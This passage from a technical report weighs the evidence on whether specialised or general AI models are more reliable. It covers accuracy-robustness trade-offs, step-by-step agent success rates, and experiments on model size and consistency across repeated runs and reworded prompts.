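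The paper also argues that specialisation can reduce expected harm, which is the sum, over all domains, of the chance that a request falls in the domain multiplied by the model's error rate there and the damage an error does. A specialised model that refuses everything outside its domain removes most of the terms from the sum. However, a filter that rejects requests outside the domain would remove the same terms for a general model, leaving only the two models' error rates inside the domain to compare. When asked about history or literature, Mini-Enedina produced repetitive, incoherent text instead of refusing. A user would notice this at once, which makes it safer than a plausible wrong answer, but software that passes the output to another program might not.

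Capacity need not stay fixed. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, start from an old idea in the social sciences that no theory can be general, accurate and simple at once. They apply it to AI models with the formula

S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β

where S is simplicity, A is accuracy, G is generality, and α and β set the shape of the curve. A lower S means more complexity, most of which the user never sees. The following values come from setting α to 2 and β to 1, purely for illustration.

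| Model | Simplicity (S) | Generality (G) | Accuracy (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| General, equally complex | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| General, more complex | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

At equal complexity, a general model is much less accurate than a specialised one. With enough extra complexity, the general model is both more general and more accurate. Hasan and colleagues use this to explain why GPT-4 overtook the finance model BloombergGPT on financial tasks.

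Hasan and colleagues argue that the extra complexity is hidden from users rather than removed. Their example is a tool that gives financial advisers at Morgan Stanley a meeting summary and a draft email within about forty seconds. The adviser sees a simple web page, but the tool depends on regulatory data pipelines, systems for managing model risk and an oversight group. Hasan and colleagues also cite the software engineer Joel Spolsky's rule that hidden complexity always leaks out somewhere, often as an unexpected failure. A large general model could therefore be more accurate than a specialised one and still surprise its users more often. Their formula has no term for stability, though, so this remains a suggestion.

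### Splitting work into small steps

An AI agent usually breaks a job into steps and calls a language model for many of them. Most of those calls are narrow and repetitive, and ordinary code reads the result, so the model has to produce exactly the expected format. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues from these premises that agents should use small specialised models by default and call a large general model only for steps that need broad reasoning or open conversation.

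The argument about output format is the one in this case most relevant to stability. A general model has learned several ways to write a database request and may occasionally use one that the surrounding program cannot read. The Nvidia researchers propose training a small model on a single format so that it is less likely to use another. This supports narrow training rather than small size, since a developer could train a large model on a single format too. Software can also enforce a format on any model by blocking tokens that would break it.

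Their argument for small size is mainly about cost. They estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters, and that fine-tuning it takes only a few hours of processor time. They also examined three open-source agents and estimated how many of their calls to large models a specialised small model could handle:

- 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company whose staff are AI agents
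- 40% in Open Operator, which automates office workflows
- 70% in Cradle, which operates computer programs by looking at the screen

The researchers based these figures on what the calls are for, without replacing the models and rerunning the agents. If the figure for MetaGPT is right and all its calls cost the same, moving 60% of them to a model 20 times cheaper would cut the bill by 57%. A model 30 times cheaper would cut it by only 58%, because the calls left with the large model would already account for nearly all the remaining cost.

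Even the saving per call is uncertain. A provider can keep a popular general model busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a company's own specialised model may sit idle for much of the day. A specialised model that is 20 times cheaper per call when fully used has no cost advantage if it is in use only 5% of the time and the general model is always in use. The Nvidia researchers accept that this objection is valid and say that the question is still open.

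The other objection they raise against themselves, that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, rests on scaling laws, the observed regularities by which performance improves as models grow, and on research suggesting that large models have a "semantic hub" that connects ideas across languages and subjects. Their reply has four parts:

- Studies of scaling laws keep a model's design constant, but small models can do better with designs of their own.
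- Developers can fine-tune a small model until it is reliable enough for the task.
- Small models are cheap enough to do more computation for each answer.
- Agents break work into steps so simple that abstract understanding adds little.

The argument about fine-tuning compares a fine-tuned small model with a large one that has not been fine-tuned, so it mixes the effect of scope with the effect of size. Extra computation helps with random errors but not with consistent ones. If a small model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, taking the majority answer from three runs raises its accuracy to 97%. The argument about simple steps assumes that the work has already been divided well. In some of the systems described, a large model does the dividing.

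Small differences in the success rate at each step matter because they compound. If a job has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the job, then the job succeeds with probability p^n. This is the formula for pass^k, with different steps in place of repeated runs.

| Success at each step | Job of 5 steps | Job of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
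| 90% | 59% | 12% |

Raising a model's success rate at each step from 95% to 99% would more than double the share of 20-step jobs it finishes correctly, whether the model is specialised or general. Dividing a job into more steps can make it less likely to be finished, even if each step is more reliable. A large model that takes five steps, with a 95% success rate at each, finishes the job 77% of the time, but small models that need 20 steps at 98% finish it only 67% of the time.

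These figures assume that errors at different steps are independent and that nothing repairs them. Suppose that 5% of an airline's customers write in a language its refund agent handles badly, so that every step fails for them and no step fails for anyone else. Each step then succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole job. If each of 20 steps instead failed for a different 5% of customers, every job would fail. A 20-step job whose steps each succeed 95% of the time could therefore succeed anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the range is 80% to 99%. Independence is one possibility within these ranges, and agents' errors may be far from independent.

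Overlap between failures could even count against using a separate specialised model for each step. If one general model handles every step, it may fail repeatedly on the same difficult requests. Models trained separately may fail on different requests, so a larger share of jobs would contain at least one failure. Checking for errors and retrying can matter as much as the choice of model. If a check catches four out of five errors and the retry always works, a 95% success rate per step rises to 99%, and the success rate on a 20-step job rises from 36% to 82%.

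### Accuracy and resistance to hostile changes

The best-known mathematical result about accuracy and robustness concerns image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and able to withstand such changes.

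Their proof uses an artificial task. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier must predict y from one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature identifies the label only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise and identifies the label 99.9% of the time, so a classifier trained for the highest accuracy will rely on the weak features. Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This change is tiny compared with the natural spread of the weak features, but it can shift their average to the other side of zero, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1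 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

The theorem covers every classifier between these extremes. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

p / (1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76%.

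The multiplier comes from cases in which the strong and weak features disagree. Without an attack, the weak features taken together are nearly always right, so a disagreement usually means that the strong feature is wrong, which happens in 5% of cases. Under attack, the weak features are nearly always wrong, so the two disagree whenever the strong feature is right, which happens in 95% of cases. If the classifier follows the strong feature in a fifth of disagreements, instead of always following the weak features, it loses one point of ordinary accuracy (a fifth of 5%) and gains 19 points of accuracy under attack (a fifth of 95%).

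Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, an ordinary classifier was 92.2% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 0% under one of their stronger attacks. Training on altered images raised accuracy under attack to 41.9% but lowered ordinary accuracy to 79.6%. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool.

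Neither result proves that the conflict is unavoidable in real data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart differently labelled images are in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels was 0.212 apart, while attackers are usually allowed to make changes of up to 0.031 on the same scale. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class will still be right after any change smaller than r. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to such data. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, however, the bell curves overlap, so examples with different labels can be arbitrarily close.

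Yang and colleagues proved that a suitable classifier exists, but their proof does not provide a way to train one. On CIFAR-10, their best network under attack reached 52.3% accuracy on attacked images and 84.7% on ordinary images, while an ordinarily trained network reached 0% and 93.8%. They attribute the remaining gap to current training methods. Tsipras and colleagues have also softened their claim. They wrote in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR that a tension exists, but changed this to "may exist" in the revised paper.

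Whichever side is right about images, the theorem does not compare specialised models with general ones. All the classifiers it covers do the same task on the same data, and the limit applies to them whatever their size. The theorem also assumes an opponent who searches for the most damaging change, while most buyers need robustness to harmless changes such as a new date format. Rabanser and colleagues excluded hostile attacks from the scope of their study for this reason. If the theorem has any lesson for specialisation, that lesson may count against specialising, because training a model for the highest possible score in one domain encourages it to use every weak clue that works there, and some of those clues may stop working when conditions change.

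### Broad training data

The argument from distribution shift favours general models. A model does worse on inputs unlike its training data. Broad training data contain more kinds of wording, format and subject than narrow data, so fewer inputs should be new to a general model. Mini-Enedina, which was trained on program-generated problems, could do worse if an engineer phrased a question unusually.

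The size of the advantage depends on how often unfamiliar requests arrive. Suppose a specialised model is right on 98% of familiar requests and 50% of unfamiliar ones, while a general model is right on 93% of both. The specialised model does better overall only if unfamiliar requests make up less than about 10% of the total. A benchmark that contains only familiar requests would show the specialised model five points ahead, but would not show that a larger share of unfamiliar requests could reverse that lead.

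However, a model can be trained on a kind of input without learning the right response to it. EPFL argues for restricted sources because internet text contains errors, and Leitão Filho and colleagues add that training on more text of the same quality only makes a model learn those errors more precisely. Broad data may therefore make a model's answers more consistent when the wording changes without making them more correct.

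A specialised model can also start from a general model trained on broad data, as Meditron did with Llama 2. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a model keeps the benefit of its broad early training, and some researchers have measured a loss of robustness after fine-tuning.

### Perfect accuracy

The remaining argument against the trade-off is that a model that is always right is always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this only when accuracy is perfect. They compare it to how a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly fair, because it makes no errors that could affect one group more than another. They expect imperfect scores to remain the norm, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

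The argument also has some force for models with less than perfect scores. A model that scores 90% must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.64, and one that scores 99% at least 0.96, so the higher the score, the less erratic a model can be. Outcome consistency is therefore not fully independent of capability at high scores, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their dimensions of reliability as independent of it.

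Even so, a very high score may not be enough for work that repeats many times. The company that categorises the same Uber ride 500 times might use a model with a 99% chance of choosing the right category each time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 500 entries are right is under 1%. At 99.9%, it is about 61%. A less capable model that always categorises that ride correctly would serve the company better for this task, even if it did badly on others.

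Rabanser and colleagues also have evidence that improving accuracy does not automatically make models stable. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench and barely visible gains on GAIA. All 15 models were general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the results undermine the claim that capability is enough for stability but do not show that specialised models would have done better.

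### What each argument predicts

Each argument implies a result that an experiment could contradict.

| Argument | Comparison | Expected result if the argument is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed capacity | A specialised and a general model with the same parameters and computing budget | The specialised model is more accurate in its domain, and its lead grows as the general model covers more domains |
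| Extra complexity | A specialised model and a much larger general one | The general model can win even in the specialised model's domain |
| Small steps | A working agent before and after small fine-tuned models take over its routine calls | Costs and format errors fall, and the agent completes at least as many whole jobs |
| Hostile changes | Models for the same task, with and without training against attacks | Resistance to attack costs some ordinary accuracy |
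| Broad training data | A specialised and a general model on familiar inputs, then on altered ones | The general model loses less accuracy when the inputs change |
| Perfect accuracy | Models with equal benchmark scores | Their consistency is also about equal |

The predictions about fixed capacity and broad training data can both be true if the specialised model performs better than the general one on familiar inputs but worse on unfamiliar ones.

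Few of these predictions concern whether a model gives the same result twice. Supporters of specialised models need a further premise to predict that these models will be more consistent. The most plausible one comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who suspect that larger models vary more because they know more ways to do a task. If that is the cause, training a model on one way of doing a task should make it vary less between runs, even when its size and benchmark score stay the same.

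## Experiments that vary model size

If larger models vary more from run to run because they have learned more ways to do a task, the effect should appear when researchers give the same tasks to models of different sizes. Several groups have done this, almost always with general models. Smaller models were steadier in some experiments and larger models in others. These experiments can't show whether a specialised model is steadier than a general model of the same size.

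### Running the same task again

Rabanser and colleagues report the result that most favours small models. They ran 15 models five times on each GAIA and τ-bench task. The models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026 and range from light ones such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash to flagships such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but the smaller ones were often at least as consistent.

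The researchers suggested that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but they did not test this. An experiment could test it by giving a large model a fixed procedure for each task and checking whether its runs then differ less.

Weak models can score high on consistency by always failing the same tasks, but other features of the study could also produce the same pattern. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts for these models, so "smaller" here means a lighter model in a company's range, and several of the light models are also among the oldest. The Princeton team set the temperature to zero for other models but could not do so for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because providers fix their temperature. Some light models therefore ran without random word choice, while some flagships probably ran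 with it. Reasoning models were still more reliable overall, but the difference in settings could have hidden or reversed a difference in consistency.

Small models have a clearer advantage when consistency is measured by identical wording. *Are LLMs reliable?* (2025) had models write the same clinical note several times from the same prompt. Meta's Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude Haiku produced identical text every time. In the Anthropic, Meta and Mistral families, the smaller models repeated their wording more exactly than the larger ones. The larger models wrote more correct notes, except in the Mistral family. But the meaning of the notes was more than 96% consistent for every model, including those that never produced the same text twice.

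In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) gave eight models, with 8 to 675 billion parameters, the same written prompts two to five times and asked them to list the rules, conditions and other parts of each prompt. Most of the prompts marked their rules explicitly, so the task was largely copying. He measured agreement between two lists by dividing the number of items in both by the number in either, which is looser than matching exact wording but stricter than matching meaning. If one run lists ten items and the next lists the same ten plus two more, the agreement is 10/12, or 0.83. The models' averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.96.

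Three model families had two members in the test, which allowed a comparison within each family:

- OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.39 on the 18 prompts that it and gpt-oss-20b both completed, while the smaller model averaged 0.77. If the two were really equal, a gap that large would appear by chance less than once in 200 tries.
- Mistral's 675-billion-parameter model scored 0.06 higher than its 8-billion-parameter model, a gap that could easily be due to chance.
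- The two MiniMax models had only two prompts in common, and both scored perfectly on them.

Sarkar concludes that enlarging a model can make it much less reproducible, but that the data do not support a general pattern. His second test, on 19 instruction files from public software repositories that did not mark their rules, also gives reason to doubt one. Average agreement was only 0.22, and the best and worst of the 11 models were almost the same size. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 0.73, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, with 30 billion, scored 0.05.

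He could identify the least reproducible model but not the most reproducible one. When he repeatedly redrew the sample of prompts and ranked the models again, gpt-oss-120b came last in 99% of the redraws, but the two best models each kept their place in only 68%. The most reproducible models also did not give the most accurate lists when he checked them against the marked rules. The provider withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks, so nobody can repeat the original test exactly.

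In a simpler task, larger models were more consistent. Mikaelson and colleagues gave fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, a choice between a gamble and a guaranteed amount, testing up to three sizes per generation. In each generation, the larger models' break-even amounts varied less between runs and changed less when the researchers altered the answer format or the order of the options. The models ran at temperature 1, so random word choice could make their answers vary.

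The results fit the researchers' idea that newer models are steadier because they calculate the expected payoff, which is 10 tokens for this gamble. Among the full-size models, the break-even amount rose from 7.57 tokens in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. The researchers count 9.49 as risk-neutral because the guaranteed amounts went up in whole tokens and a risk-neutral model switches between 9 and 10.

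To test this explanation, Mikaelson and colleagues used realistic scenarios in which models tended to be cautious. When a bad result meant only less revenue or fewer trips, small changes to the prompt shifted the break-even point by 0.15 to 0.24 on a standardised scale. When a bad result had a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, the shift was only 0.01 to 0.06. The models were equally far from the neutral answer in both kinds of scenario, so arithmetic alone does not explain why they were steadier in the second. The researchers tentatively propose that a model is steady when the situation leaves only one rule to follow.

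That proposal is compatible with the Princeton explanation. A gamble has one best rule, which a capable model can find and apply every time. A GAIA question that requires web searches and file reading can have many good solutions, and a capable model may use a different one on each run. If so, greater ability would make a model more consistent on tasks with one best method and might make it less consistent on tasks with several good ones, but neither group tested this on both kinds of task.

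### Changing the wording

*Same Question, Different Answers* has the most systematic data on model size and rewording. The Maryland group tested six versions of Qwen3 that share a design, which separates the effect of size from differences between companies better than the Princeton data do. The table gives each version's accuracy on the original wording and its mismatch rate, the share of questions where the result on the original wording differs from the most common result across all wordings. GSM8K is a set of primary-school maths problems.

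| Parameters | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K mismatch | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA mismatch | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.7% | 17.7% | 20.4% | 21.9% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1% | 11.4% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 1.1% | 21.8% |
| 4 billion | 90.8% | 5.7% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 1.7% | 20.3% |
| 8 billion | 93.2% | 4.8% | 47.4% | 15.7% | 3.0% | 16.3% |
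| 14 billion | 94.6% | 3.3% | 62.6% | 11.7% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| 32 billion | 94.2% | 4.1% | 65.2% | 13.7% | 4.2% | 15.0% |

On GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter model's mismatch rate was less than a fifth of the smallest model's, and the 4-billion model already showed most of that improvement. Going from 14 to 32 billion did not help, and the 32-billion model had the higher mismatch rate on three of the group's four benchmarks. The differences were small, about eight questions out of 989 on GSM8K. A buyer choosing between the two for stability would have no reason to pay for the 32-billion model.

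On SimpleQA, the smallest of the six models had the lowest mismatch rate because it never answered correctly. Graders sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so its grades could vary only between the last two. The 1.7-billion-parameter model answered about 1% of questions correctly and had the highest mismatch rate. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters looked even more stable than the smallest model, with a mismatch rate of 2.6%, but it declined to answer 95.3% of SimpleQA questions in a related test.

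The group's results for GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini suggest that steadiness is more closely related to accuracy than to size. On GSM8K and a set of harder maths problems, the mini model was slightly more accurate and had a slightly lower mismatch rate. On TruthfulQA, the full model did better on both measures. On SimpleQA, the full model answered 38.3% of the questions correctly and the mini model only 15.7%. This was the exception to the pattern, as the full model's mismatch rate was twice as high, at 13.9% against 6.9%.

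The largest model in a family can still be inconsistent on harder requests. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared models' ordinary accuracy on precise instructions with a stricter score that also covers variations of each instruction. On one type of instruction, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 69.2% on the ordinary measure and 12.0% on the stricter one. On instructions about the number of words in the answer, Qwen3 fell from 83.1% to 40.0%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0%. GPT-5 differs from Qwen3 in training as well as size, so size may not be the cause of its advantage.

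Tests of rewording and tests of repetition can rank models in opposite orders, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are the clearest example. The larger model was more robust to rewording on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, but in Sarkar's repetition test its answers were about half as consistent as the smaller model's.

Changes in the stakes are harder to interpret. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick barely changed their attitude to risk and stayed within 4% of neutrality. Four leading models grew more cautious as the sums rose. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, would give up about 10% of the gamble's average value for certainty at the lowest stakes and 24% at the highest. By a strict definition of stability, the two open models did better. But many people would want an adviser to take more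 care with $10 million than with $10, so the leading models' behaviour may be a strength in a financial assistant. It may still be a weakness in a test meant to predict what the model will do later with more money.

All of these changes were harmless ones, and resistance to inputs that an attacker designs to cause failure is a separate property.

### How the mix of errors changes

Hägele and colleagues also used the Qwen3 family, but asked which kind of error remains as models grow. They sorted the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, into equal groups by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about each one. Accuracy was lower in the groups with longer reasoning, which supports using reasoning length as a proxy for difficulty.

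Larger models made fewer errors in every group of questions, and the improvement was fastest on the hardest ones. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from run-to-run variation, fell on easy questions as models grew. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. They found the same overall pattern on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions.

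Squared bias and variance, the two parts of the error, shrink at different rates as models grow. Squared bias fell at about the same rate in every difficulty group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. On hard questions, a larger model can therefore be more incoherent, in the sense that variance makes up a larger share of its error, even though its total error is smaller and its answers vary less.

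Hägele and colleagues got the same result in a controlled experiment, in which they trained small networks of increasing size to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was erratic. The smaller networks stopped following the algorithm's path after a number of steps and stalled, which reduced their variance.

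Reasoning length mattered more for error-incoherence than model size. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence when their reasoning was equally long, even though the larger ones were more accurate. The researchers also split the answers to each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual for that question, and the longer ones had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. The Maryland group found that Qwen3 models were steadier under rewording with their reasoning mode switched on. These results are compatible, because switching reasoning on can help overall even if a model's errors are most erratic when it reasons longest.

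Hägele and colleagues suggest that variation shrinks more slowly on hard tasks because models can do a wider range of things as they gain abilities, which makes it harder to keep them on one course. Rabanser and colleagues' idea about solution paths is similar, but neither group has tested its explanation.

Averaging a model's answers over several attempts can partly remedy this kind of variation, at least for questions it can answer more than once. With OpenAI's o4-mini, averaging reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts but left the bias unchanged. An airline could use this method to decide whether a refund is due, but not to issue the refund, because an agent cannot take back money it has already sent.

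### Very small models

Small models could also be steadier by learning rules instead of memorising examples. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, tested this with four networks trained from scratch. The smallest had about 1,500 parameters and the largest 10.6 million, roughly 3,000 times fewer than the largest Qwen3 model above. The networks learned to add and subtract single-digit numbers, but the training data left out every problem that combined 5 and 7, such as 5 + 7 and 7 − 5.

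The smallest network solved these four problems in all 40 attempts. The three larger ones failed all 40, although they solved every training problem. Barron and White argue that the smallest network had no room to store the examples and had to find a pattern that produced them, while the others could memorise them. Training the largest network for 1.5 million steps, 50 times longer than before, did not help.

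The smallest network's advantage was very narrow. When the problems included numbers up to 19, it got none of the additions right and under 5% of the subtractions, so it had not learned arithmetic in general. After training on 50 sentences about capital cities, it reproduced only 8.2% of the facts, while each larger network reproduced all of them. The result depends on four held-out problems, and holding out a different pair of digits might have changed it. The experiment tests how networks handle new inputs, which is a form of robustness, but it does not measure consistency, since a network can consistently fail every unfamiliar problem.

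Barron and White also varied scope, so theirs is the only experiment in this group that bears on specialisation. They trained networks of nearly the same four sizes on arithmetic and capital cities together. The smallest fell from 100% on both kinds of arithmetic to 31% on addition and 39% on subtraction. The next smallest, with about 6,600 parameters, lost one to three points, and the two largest lost nothing on familiar problems. This matches the fixed-capacity argument, which predicts that sharing parameters between tasks should only hurt when there are too few for all the tasks. None of the four networks solved the held-out problems after joint training, so the smallest network lost its one advantage. Commercial small models have billions of parameters, and these results cannot show whether a single business task would come close to using all their capacity.

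### Newer generations

Much of the early concern about size comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The paper covers several model families that developers scaled up with more parameters, data and computation, and shaped with fine-tuning and human feedback. Questions that people found easy were also easier for the models. But even on easy questions, the scaled-up, shaped models were not dependable, so there was no level of difficulty below which users could safely trust them. Because size and training changed together, the results do not show that size alone caused the problem.

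Later models have eased part of this concern. Recent models were better calibrated in the Princeton tests, and the larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on both easy and hard questions. But GPT-5's score still fell eight points when instructions about word counts were varied.

The best evidence that newer models repeat their successes comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier results from 10 models on hacking challenges. Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers counted a task as within a model's reach if at least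 two attempts solved it, and then measured how often the model solved those tasks.

Newer models solved those tasks more often on five of the six benchmarks. The gain was largest on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but that result covers only 12 tasks. The gains on FrontierMath, the hacking challenges and TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, came mostly on the harder tasks. On the sixth benchmark, HealthBench, graders score models' answers to medical queries against criteria written by doctors, and the change between generations was close to zero.

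A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was correct. In half of the attempts outside the hacking challenges, the software also told the model whether each answer was right. Success rates therefore partly reflect the ability to keep trying, which doesn't help a customer who receives only one answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer from attempts without this feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

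These gains seem to conflict with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reliability has barely improved in two years, but the Princeton group and the AI Security Institute treat failures differently. Suppose an older model always fails a task and a newer one solves it half the time. In the Princeton calculation, outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, even though the newer model solves it more often. The Institute's calculation excludes the task for the older model and records a 50% success rate for the newer one.

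Neither study isolates the effect of model size. Anthropic and OpenAI change their training methods, data and reasoning settings between generations, and they do not say how the number of parameters changes. Mikaelson and colleagues' results also give reason not to expect steady progress, because Claude Opus 5, one of the newest models they tested, was the least stable of the four leading ones.

### Why the results disagree

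Task difficulty explains much of the disagreement. Outcome consistency is lowest on tasks that a model solves about half the time. As a model grows, some tasks go from never solved to sometimes solved, which lowers consistency, and others go from sometimes solved to always solved, which raises it. The table illustrates this with two invented models.

| Kind of task | Small model's success rate | Large model's success rate | Small model's outcome consistency | Large model's outcome consistency |
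|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 100% | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 50% | 90% | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Hard | 0% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, both models have an average consistency of 0.55, although the large one solves 80% of the tasks and the small one 47%. The large model is more consistent on a benchmark of easy and medium tasks (0.82 against 0.32), but the small model is more consistent on a benchmark of medium and hard tasks (0.50 against 0.32). Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model is more consistent by choosing different tasks.

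Several results from real data fit this account. Larger Qwen3 models were steadier on school maths, which they nearly always got right, while on SimpleQA the smallest model was steadiest because it got everything wrong. Across all 13 models in the Maryland study, the gap between best-case and strict accuracy was widest for models of middling accuracy. Difficulty cannot explain every result, though. Sarkar's prompts marked most of the rules the models had to copy, yet gpt-oss-120b still did much worse than the smaller gpt-oss model.

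The kind of output also matters, and it divides the studies rather neatly.

| Study | What the researchers changed between runs | What the model had to produce | Which models were steadier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Same Question, Different Answers* | The wording | One short answer | Larger, up to 14 billion parameters |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | Nothing, then format and order | One choice | Larger |
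| Rabanser and colleagues | Nothing | A long series of actions | Often smaller |
| *Are LLMs reliable?* | Nothing | A clinical note | Smaller in exact wording, with little difference in meaning |
| Sarkar | Nothing | A list of a prompt's parts | Smaller in one family, no clear difference in the others |

A model that can produce the correct short answer will usually give it, but two runs can differ at many points in a long output. Hägele and colleagues point out that variation builds up over a series of steps unless something corrects it, so a small difference early in an agent's work can change what it does later. In Sarkar's data, about half of the disagreements were about how many parts a prompt had, and only about a fifth came from using different names for the same parts. When an instruction could reasonably count as one rule or two, both lists of parts may be acceptable, but they are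 scored as inconsistent.

Rewording and repetition test different abilities. To give the same answer to two phrasings, a model has to recognise that they mean the same thing, and larger models are generally better at understanding language. When the input is identical, the model has no rewording to interpret, and its answers vary because of random word choice, tiny rounding differences and how the model responds to them. The Maryland group switched off random word choice, so we can learn little from its results about whether a model would repeat its answers in ordinary use. The Princeton team measured both abilities and found that larger models did better on rewording and often worse on repetition. Hägele and colleagues' finding about hard questions concerns a share of the errors, not their number.

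A size comparison on one kind of work therefore gives a buyer only weak evidence about another. A company that sorts invoices into fixed categories needs short answers and has mostly easy cases. Larger models were steadier under those conditions, except where a smaller one already got nearly everything right. A company that wants an agent to research suppliers over dozens of steps should expect more variation from any model, and it would need to run its own tasks several times on each candidate to find out whether the larger one varies less.

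## Direct contests between specialised and general models

The experiments on size mostly compared general models with one another. Direct contests give a specialised model and one or more general models the same task and score them the same way, which is closer to the choice a buyer faces. Few of these contests measure stability, and the organisation that built the specialised model often runs them.

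### Financial text

The financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT mainly on its own collection of financial news, regulatory filings and prices. The specialised model was large, with 50 billion parameters. Hasan and colleagues report that it was more accurate than OpenAI's general model GPT-3 at tasks such as judging the sentiment of news about a share and answering questions about bonds. It did less well outside finance.

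OpenAI's GPT-4 then beat BloombergGPT on financial tasks and remained strong on other tasks. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's extra parameters, more varied data and larger training budget. They cite Bloomberg's own paper for BloombergGPT's earlier lead and an outside evaluation for GPT-4's win. Both sources date from 2023, so BloombergGPT's lead lasted less than a year.

GPT-4's win does not show whether training on Bloomberg's data would have improved a model as large as GPT-4. Both results concern accuracy, not stability.

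### Regulatory documents

Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop (2025), in *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, measured stability as well as accuracy. Max Ashton-Lelliott is a data scientist at RegGenome, a company that turns regulations into structured data, and Robert Wardrop is a University of Cambridge finance professor who founded the research project that RegGenome belongs to. RegGenome built the specialised model and supplied the test pages, categories and answer key. Nearly 100 regulators and commercial customers use its data, according to *Study* (2025), Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement of the results, so the company had a clear interest in the outcome.

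The models read 713 pages of anti-money-laundering rules and tagged each page with the obligations it contained. They chose from 164 detailed categories, which belong to 19 broad ones, and a page could have several tags. The contestants fell into three groups:

- RegGenome's model, which the company made by fine-tuning the 24-billion-parameter Mistral 3 Instruct on pages that its analysts had tagged
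- six general models that ran on their providers' servers: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, GPT-5, and xAI's Grok-4
- four open general models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, including the original Mistral 3 Instruct, which ran on a server that the researchers controlled

Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop call their own model small, although it is more than twice the Nvidia researchers' limit.

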